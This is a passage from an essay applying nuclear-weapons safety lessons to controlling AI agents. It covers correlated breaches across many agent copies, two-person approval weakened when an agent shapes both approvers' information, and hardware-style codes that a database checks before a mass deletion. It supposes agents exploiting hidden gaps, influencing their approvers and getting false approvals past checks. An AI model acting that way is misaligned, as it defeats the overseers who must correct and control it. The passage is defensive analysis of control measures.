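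Numerical criteria need the most care. Engineers can estimate how often random faults will occur together, but an agent that finds a gap may use it every time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier on a given day. If their failures are independent, the company should expect about one breach a day. If they all depend on the same hidden gap, there may be no breaches for years and then 1,000 in one day. The average is the same, but a team that can repair one breach a day could not cope with 1,000 at once.

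Two-person approval also works differently with an AI agent, because the agent can influence both people. Lin points out that a leader who gets information only from an AI system has no independent basis for a decision, even if the leader formally has the final say. In the 1979 false alarm, someone had to look beyond the sensor data to find the mistake. A second approver for a coding agent should likewise check the database directly instead of reading the agent's summary.

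Panda suggests extending the screening of nuclear personnel to people who work with powerful military AI. This could help against a reckless employee, but the officers who cheated at Malmstrom had passed such screening. Screening staff also doesn't address the AI agent itself, which may be replaced before it has a long enough record to judge.

A code still works if the agent cannot read it, generate it or bypass the part that checks it. The Army faced the risk of a bypass with the Pershing II missile, whose computerised launch exercises counted down to one second before take-off. Stevens thought the plan left room for a deliberate unauthorised launch and formally dissented. An Army captain, John Wagner, solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that only a coded signal could operate. The launch computer could then finish its countdown without being able to fire the missile.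 A company can similarly make the database itself check the code before a mass deletion, so that the deletion fails even if the agent has got a false approval past every other program.
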